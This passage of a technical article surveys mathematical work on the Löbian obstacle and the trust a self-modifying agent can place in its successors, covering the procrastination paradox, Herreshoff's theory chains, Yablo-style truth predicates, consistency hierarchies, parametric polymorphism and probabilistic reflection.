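Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the idea of the proof with a story about a button. An agent wants someone to press the button at some point and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to do nothing. The same reasoning applies at every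 later step, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Yudkowsky had already written a note with that title for a workshop in December 2013, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

To get the theorem, imagine an infinite line of agents, numbered from 0, where agent n uses Tₙ. Each agent follows the rule "press the button unless my theory proves that a later agent will press it". This rule refers to what theories prove about the rule itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. Now reason in Tₙ about agent n + 1:

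1. If agent n + 1 presses the button, then an agent after n presses it.
2. If agent n + 1 does not press it, then by the rule Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n + 1 will. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so an agent after n + 1 will press it.
3. In both cases, an agent after n presses the button.

For every n, Tₙ proves that a later agent presses the button, so agent n does not press it. No agent presses the button, so every Tₙ has proved something false.

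The argument doesn't use ψ or ZF, so no change to Herreshoff's condition can avoid it. It does require that arithmetic can express what each theory in the sequence proves. A sequence too complicated for arithmetic to express in this way would avoid the argument, but agents could not then work out which theory their successors use.

Every agent's reasoning is correct if the next agent's is, but the line has no last agent whose reasoning depends on nobody else's. The rising hierarchy does have such an agent, the one using T, which trusts no successor and has to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares make a similar point about an agent that uses ZFC and could leave the button to an exact copy of itself. The agent presses the button by default, and leaves it to the copy only if it can prove that doing so is at least as good. Because of Löb's theorem, it cannot prove this, so it presses the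 button. They conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way round the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back. The danger extends beyond formal proofs, since they report that a system designed to avoid the obstacle with probabilities procrastinates in almost the same way.

Deadlines and discounting both give agents a reason not to put off pressing the button, and for many practical goals they may be enough. If the button must be pressed by step 1,000, the agent at that step cannot wait, and the agent before it can work this out. Under discounting, a later press is worth less. But these fixes do not cover every goal someone might want to give an agent. Few people would think it almost as good for civilisation to last a fixed number of years, however large, as for it to last indefinitely. The theorem is also about the theories rather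 than the goals, so a deadline removes one occasion for acting on a false statement, but the theories still prove that statement.

### Truth predicates in reverse

The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* uses Herreshoff's repair to look for axioms for a sequence of languages with no bottom, like the one Kripke described. It adds predicates True₀, True₁, True₂ and so on to the language of arithmetic. The T-schema for Trueₙ covers sentences whose truth predicates all have indices higher than n, rather than lower as in Tarski's hierarchy.

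If these axioms hold unconditionally, they seem to lead back to the simple chain. The theory with the axioms for Trueₙ and all higher indices should be able to use Trueₙ to prove that the next theory is sound, by the same induction on the length of proofs that establishes the soundness of PA. Each theory would then trust the next unconditionally, and all of them would be inconsistent. The post only sketches this argument, and the axioms would have to be strong enough to support the induction.

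So the post adds the condition ψ(n) to the T-schema for Trueₙ. As before, PA can check each instance of ψ, so every particular T-equivalence is still available. But the result is unsound because of a paradox devised by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. It concerns an infinite list of sentences Y₀, Y₁, Y₂, …, each of which says that all the sentences after it are untrue. If Y₀ is true, then Y₁ and all the sentences after it are untrue. But Y₁ says only that the sentences after it are untrue, so Y₁ is also true, which is a contradiction. Hence Y₀ is untrue, and by the same reasoning so is every other sentence on the list. But then all the sentences after Y₀ are untrue, which makes Y₀ true.

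Yablo's list is a counterpart to Tarski's liar in which each sentence refers only to later ones. In the line of agents, "an agent after n presses the button" amounts to "for some later k, Tₖ does not prove that an agent after k presses the button". This is similar to a sentence on Yablo's list, but with "some" in place of "all" and provability in place of truth.

In the post's system, Yₙ becomes "for every m greater than n, Yₘ is not trueₘ". It mentions only indices above n, so the T-schema for Trueₙ covers it. The derivation then runs:

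1. Yₙ implies that Yₙ₊₁ is not trueₙ₊₁, and so, by the T-schema, that Yₙ₊₁ fails.
2. Yₙ also implies that Yₘ is not trueₘ for any m above n + 1. This is Yₙ₊₁ itself.
3. So the theory refutes Yₙ, for each particular n.
4. By the T-schema again, it proves that Y₁ is not true₁, that Y₂ is not true₂, and so on for every index.

The statements in line 4 are exactly the instances of the general claim Y₀. The theory proves every instance of Y₀ but also proves the negation of Y₀, as T₀ did with ψ. No interpretation of the truth predicates over the ordinary whole numbers makes all the theory's theorems true. If the theory could also combine the statements in line 4 into one general statement, it would be inconsistent.

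A comment under the post proposes a variant that avoids that outcome, provided that ZF is consistent. It changes ψ(n) to "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF" and adapts a consistency proof credited to Jacob Hilton. Suppose again that ZF is inconsistent and that 3 is the first such code. One can then let True₃ and every later predicate apply to nothing. True₂ applies to the true sentences that use only those later predicates, True₁ to the true sentences that use only True₂ and later ones, and True₀ to those that use only True₁ and later ones. The result is a small Tarskian hierarchy with its numbering reversed. The rest of the argument is the same as for T₀, although the comment leaves open how to define "uses only later predicates" when a sentence quantifies over the indices, as Yablo's sentences do. According to the post, the system is unlikely to be very useful even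 if it is consistent, because it is still unsound.

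## Weaker trust and other ways around Löb's theorem

The procrastination argument rules out an endless chain of sound theories only if each theory trusts the next about every statement of arithmetic. But if an agent has one particular goal with a simple logical form, it only has to trust its successor about statements of that form.

### Trusting only that the next theory is consistent

In December 2013 Fallenstein and Christiano replaced the soundness schema in Herreshoff's chain with a single sentence. Tₙ is now PA plus one axiom:

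If ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As before, PA can check each ψ(n), so each theory proves that the next is consistent. The consistency argument for Herreshoff's chain works here too, but these theories are also sound. The only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and this is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So no agent in this chain will run a search for a contradiction in set theory and count on it to succeed.

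Consistency may seem too little to rely on, since a consistent theory can prove false statements. But it is enough for goals of the form "this never happens", provided that a computer can check whether it has happened by any given time. Suppose the goal is that the world is never destroyed, and that Tₙ₊₁ proves that the world survives if the successor does b. The parent can then reason in Tₙ:

1. Suppose the successor does b and the world is destroyed at some time t.
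2. A finite calculation shows this, so Tₙ₊₁ proves that b leads to the destruction of the world.
3. Tₙ₊₁ also proves that b does not, so it is inconsistent. But Tₙ proves that it is consistent.
4. So if the successor does b, the world is never destroyed.

The two registers fit this pattern if they have a deadline, because a computer can then check the outcome. A goal such as "someone presses the button at some point" does not fit, because if nobody ever presses it, no finite calculation can show this, and a consistent theory can still prove that someone will.

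The theories still get weaker along the chain, but Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited under one standard measure, which assigns each theory an ordinal according to its strength. The ordinals never rise along the chain and cannot fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

The chain does not need set theory either. One can let ψ(n) mean "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T₀". PA then proves that if T₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to a theory built from PA by adding consistency statements finitely many times. Anyone who believes that all those theories are consistent should therefore believe that T₀ is consistent too.

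### How far trust can go

Logicians already knew of such chains. Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found that it could, even with sound theories that contain PA (Łełyk and Walsh 2025, *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*). But PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, that *every* theory in it proves the next consistent. Suppose it could for some sequence, and let A be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

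1. If PA proves A, then so does each Tₙ, because it contains PA. So Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so A is true.
3. PA can follow this reasoning. It therefore proves "if PA proves A, then A" and, by Löb's theorem, A itself.

Since PA is sound, all the theories would be inconsistent. A working chain therefore needs a condition that PA can verify in each case but cannot prove in general, and ψ(n) is such a condition.

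The logician Albert Visser used nearly the same trick as Herreshoff to build a chain with the full soundness schema. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, the condition is that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Visser's theories are also consistent but unsound.

There are infinitely many grades between consistency and full soundness. A Πₙ statement consists of n alternating quantifiers, beginning with "for every", followed by a condition that a computer can check. A Σₙ statement is the same but begins with "there is". A theory is n-consistent if adding any true Πₙ statement to it never produces a contradiction. Such a theory proves no false Σₙ or Πₙ₊₁ statements, and this determines which goals an agent can rely on it for.

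| What each theory proves about the next | Goals covered | Example | Can a computer list such a chain, if the theories themselves have the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | "This never happens" | The world is never destroyed | Yes |
| 1-consistency | Also "this happens eventually" and "whenever this happens, that follows eventually" | Every request gets an answer | Yes |
| 2-consistency | Also "from some time on, this is always so" | Every fault is eventually repaired for good | No |
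| Full soundness schema | Any goal that arithmetic can express | | No |

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved the results for 1-consistency and 2-consistency. For 2-consistency, let D be the statement that such a chain exists, and reason from D in a weak theory of arithmetic:

1. Take a chain T₀, T₁, T₂, … of the required kind. T₀ is 2-consistent.
2. Remove T₀. "Each remaining theory proves that the next is 2-consistent" is a true Π₂ statement, so adding it to T₀ produces no contradiction.
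3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. T₀ with the added statement therefore proves that T₁, T₂, … is a chain of the required kind, which is D. So T₀ is consistent with D.
4. Arithmetic together with D has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

Line 2 fails for 1-consistent theories, which need only be compatible with true Π₁ statements.

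The procrastination argument leads to the same limit. There, "agent k presses the button" means that Tₖ has no proof of a certain statement. "A later agent presses the button" is then a Σ₂ statement: there is a later k such that no number codes such a proof. The argument therefore needs only the trust that 2-consistency provides. If a computer can confirm whether each agent has pressed the button, "someone will press it" is only Σ₁. A 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ₁ statement, so an agent that demands a proof will not leave the button to successors who never press it.

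Pakhomov and Walsh's chain for 1-consistency uses false axioms, chosen so that they have no false consequences of the kinds that matter. A construction by Łełyk and Walsh, applied to PA, gives a chain whose axioms are all true. An endless chain of sound theories can therefore support goals about what eventually happens as well as what never happens. All known chains rely on self-reference or other special devices, and it may be impossible to build one from theories that mathematicians use for other purposes.

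Could a chain for 2-consistency exist if no computer can list it? *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives a version of this as an open question. A computer could still list the axioms of each single theory, but finding the next theory might require, for example, a device that can tell whether any given program halts. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the chain:

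- If the formula says which sentences are axioms of Tₙ, such a chain exists, and a Π₁ formula is enough to describe it.
- If the formula says which program lists the axioms of Tₙ, and each theory must use that formula to prove that the next is 2-consistent, then no Σ₂ formula works. This rules out every chain that the halting device could compute, though a Π₂ formula does work.

The description by programs is closer to how agents work, since a parent has to install a particular program in its successor. In either case, no single program could specify which theory each agent in the line should pass on.

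### One theory and an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also contains a construction by Fallenstein called parametric polymorphism, in which parent and child use the same theory. The language of PA gets a new symbol κ, which stands for some whole number, and no axiom says which. The theory Tκ consists of PA and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom:

If κ > 0, then for every number x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

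Löb's theorem does not make this theory inconsistent, because Tκ does not infer φ from the existence of a proof of φ. It infers a version of φ about a smaller number, and only if κ is not 0. Induction shows that every theorem of Tκ is true whichever whole number κ stands for:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, because their condition fails. The theorems then follow from PA and are true.
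- Suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the axioms say that whatever Tκ proves is true with n in place of κ. This is what we have just supposed, so the axioms are true, and so are all the theorems.

To use Tκ, an agent needs a goal that divides into steps. It takes action b only if Tκ proves that the world will then stay safe for the next κ steps. Suppose the parent agent is considering building a child that will act one step later.

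1. The child will act only if Tκ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that the child's action keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The parent verifies that the world stays safe during the step in which it builds the child. This makes κ steps in all.
4. If κ is 0, there are no steps to keep safe.

So the parent may build the child, and the child may build its own child for the same reason.

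The drawback is that the agent is uncertain about κ. It can't even prove that κ > 0, and as far as it can tell, its successors may become unreliable after κ steps. It builds them anyway because its goal covers only those κ steps. Someone outside the system can see that the agent's safety theorem is true for every value of κ, so the world stays safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever.

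Tκ is also no stronger than PA for statements that do not mention κ, because replacing κ with 0 throughout a proof in Tκ turns it into a proof in PA. Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then PA is consistent" but does not prove that PA is consistent.

Counting down through whole numbers cannot handle goals that do not divide into steps, such as getting the button pressed at some point. Fallenstein later worked on a version that counts down through ordinals instead, which allows goals such as "do this eventually, but you may choose the deadline later".

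### Four aims

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff judged such constructions against four aims:

- **Indefinite tiling:** each agent can build the next, without end, and their theories never fall below some fixed strength.
- **Coherent quantified belief:** an agent that proves that it can prove φ(0), φ(1) and every other instance also proves "for every n, φ(n)".
- **Reflective trust:** an agent that knows it could prove something can act on it without writing out the proof, which might be astronomically long.
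- **Naturalistic trust:** an agent can also rely on a proof that another agent, such as an assistant, has found.

Weaver (2013) showed in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that coherent quantified belief is impossible as stated. Let S be any consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list. For each number g, consider the statement "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If the statement is true, S can prove it by calculation. If it is false, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves that every instance is provable in S. If S could then infer that the statement holds for all g, it would prove its own consistency.

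Both constructions therefore achieve only a weaker form of this aim, and the same is true of the two kinds of trust.

| Aim | Herreshoff's chain | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite tiling | Yes, with a slightly weaker theory each time | Yes, with the same theory each time |
| Coherent quantified belief | Tₙ proves the general statement if it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves every instance | Tκ proves the general statement for κ − 1, if κ > 0 |
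| Reflective trust | In what the agent's later self will prove in Tₙ₊₁ | In the agent's own theorems, for κ − 1, if κ > 0 |
| Naturalistic trust | In agents further along the chain | In any agent that uses Tκ, for κ − 1, if κ > 0 |

Herreshoff's chain works for any goal that arithmetic can express, but its theories prove a false statement. Two agents that use the same Tₙ also cannot rely on each other's unseen proofs, so the chain suits a series of successors better than a group of agents working together. Parametric polymorphism lets agents with the same theory rely on each other's proofs and proves nothing false, but it works only for goals that divide into steps. Weaver thought both constructions were clever but "nonstandard", and suspected that this was unavoidable.

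### Changing the rule instead of the theory

A designer could leave the agent's theory unchanged and let the agent act on a proof that A is provable whenever it could act on a proof of A. Weaver observed that this rule covers an assistant's report and proofs too long to write out. The rule fails if the agent proves only "A is true or A is provable", because it may be unable to prove either part by itself.

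Weaver's own solution adds a predicate "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. One may infer from A that A is assertible, but not the reverse. The law of excluded middle does not hold for sentences that contain the predicate. The theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, and agents may act on "A is assertible" as they would on A. This is enough if the successor only proves theorems, but for successors that act, Weaver adds an infinite list of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly one larger than the next. Standard whole numbers cannot form such a list.

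Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, obtained basic tiling by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. Payor traces this idea to about 2012. Whoever builds the first agent must still believe that what is provably safe is safe.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program that always reaches a decision can accept exactly the updates that are real improvements. For any such program, they construct an update that runs the program on the update itself, then performs badly if the program accepts it and well if the program rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The result also holds for programs that toss coins, even if they may err up to a third of the time.

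Proof-based agents already face this limit, because they reject good successors whose safety they cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that testing a fixed number of candidates for a limited time allows correct decisions, but only about performance on the tests. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

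Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but that a relative of the liar paradox does arise. An example is the sentence "you assign me a probability of less than 30 per cent", addressed to an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly. If the agent assigns less than 30 per cent, the sentence is true and the agent knows this, so it should assign 100 per cent. If it assigns 30 per cent or more, the sentence is false and the agent should assign 0.

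Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed in 2013 that an agent should know its own probabilities only approximately. Write P(φ) for the probability it assigns to φ. Their reflection principle is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

They proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies this for every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. The troublesome sentence gets a probability of exactly 30 per cent. The agent is certain that this probability lies between 29.9 and 30.1 per cent, or within any narrower interval around 30, but it isn't certain whether the probability is below 30. Tarski's theorem rules out an exact truth predicate of this kind, but allowing an arbitrarily small error avoids the contradiction.

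The proof gives no practical way to compute such probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the approach as a partial way around the Löbian obstacle and treats approximate trust in a successor over a limited period as enough.

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to rewrite itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. If the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once, and only outward behaviour affects utility, it follows almost immediately that the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. Any plan that involves rewriting has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. But this result does not respect the Vingean principle, because an agent that has already worked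 out its whole plan is not trusting a future self whose choices it cannot predict.

Their main theorem is about agents that choose one action at a time. These agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent has to choose a red or a green button twice, forgetting its first choice in between. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases by assumption. It also allows a rewrite to fix only one future action. The comparison runs as follows:

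1. Rewriting itself to do a later is worth the same as not rewriting itself and doing a later anyway. (This assumes that the world does not reward or punish the rewriting itself.)
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later one.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later action is whichever one belongs to the best combination, even though it does not know which that is.
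4. The later action in the best combination is the one its own decision rule will select. (This assumes that there are no coordination failures.)
5. The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule.

So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, although it may be indifferent. Line 3 is an assumption called "Faith in Joint Argmax". Much like the soundness schema for A1, it connects what the later self will select with how well things will turn out. Löb's theorem does not forbid this assumption, but it is a strong one. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, which brings back the difficulties that the reflection principle addresses.

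Agents with limited computing power also need probabilities for mathematical facts they have not yet worked out. MIRI's framework for this is logical induction, and *Seeking Collaborators* reports only a limited tiling result for agents that use it. A follow-up to the 2025 theorem, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens line 3 so that the agent may overestimate or underestimate its later choices at first, as long as the shortfall that matters for the proof shrinks to zero on average as it learns.
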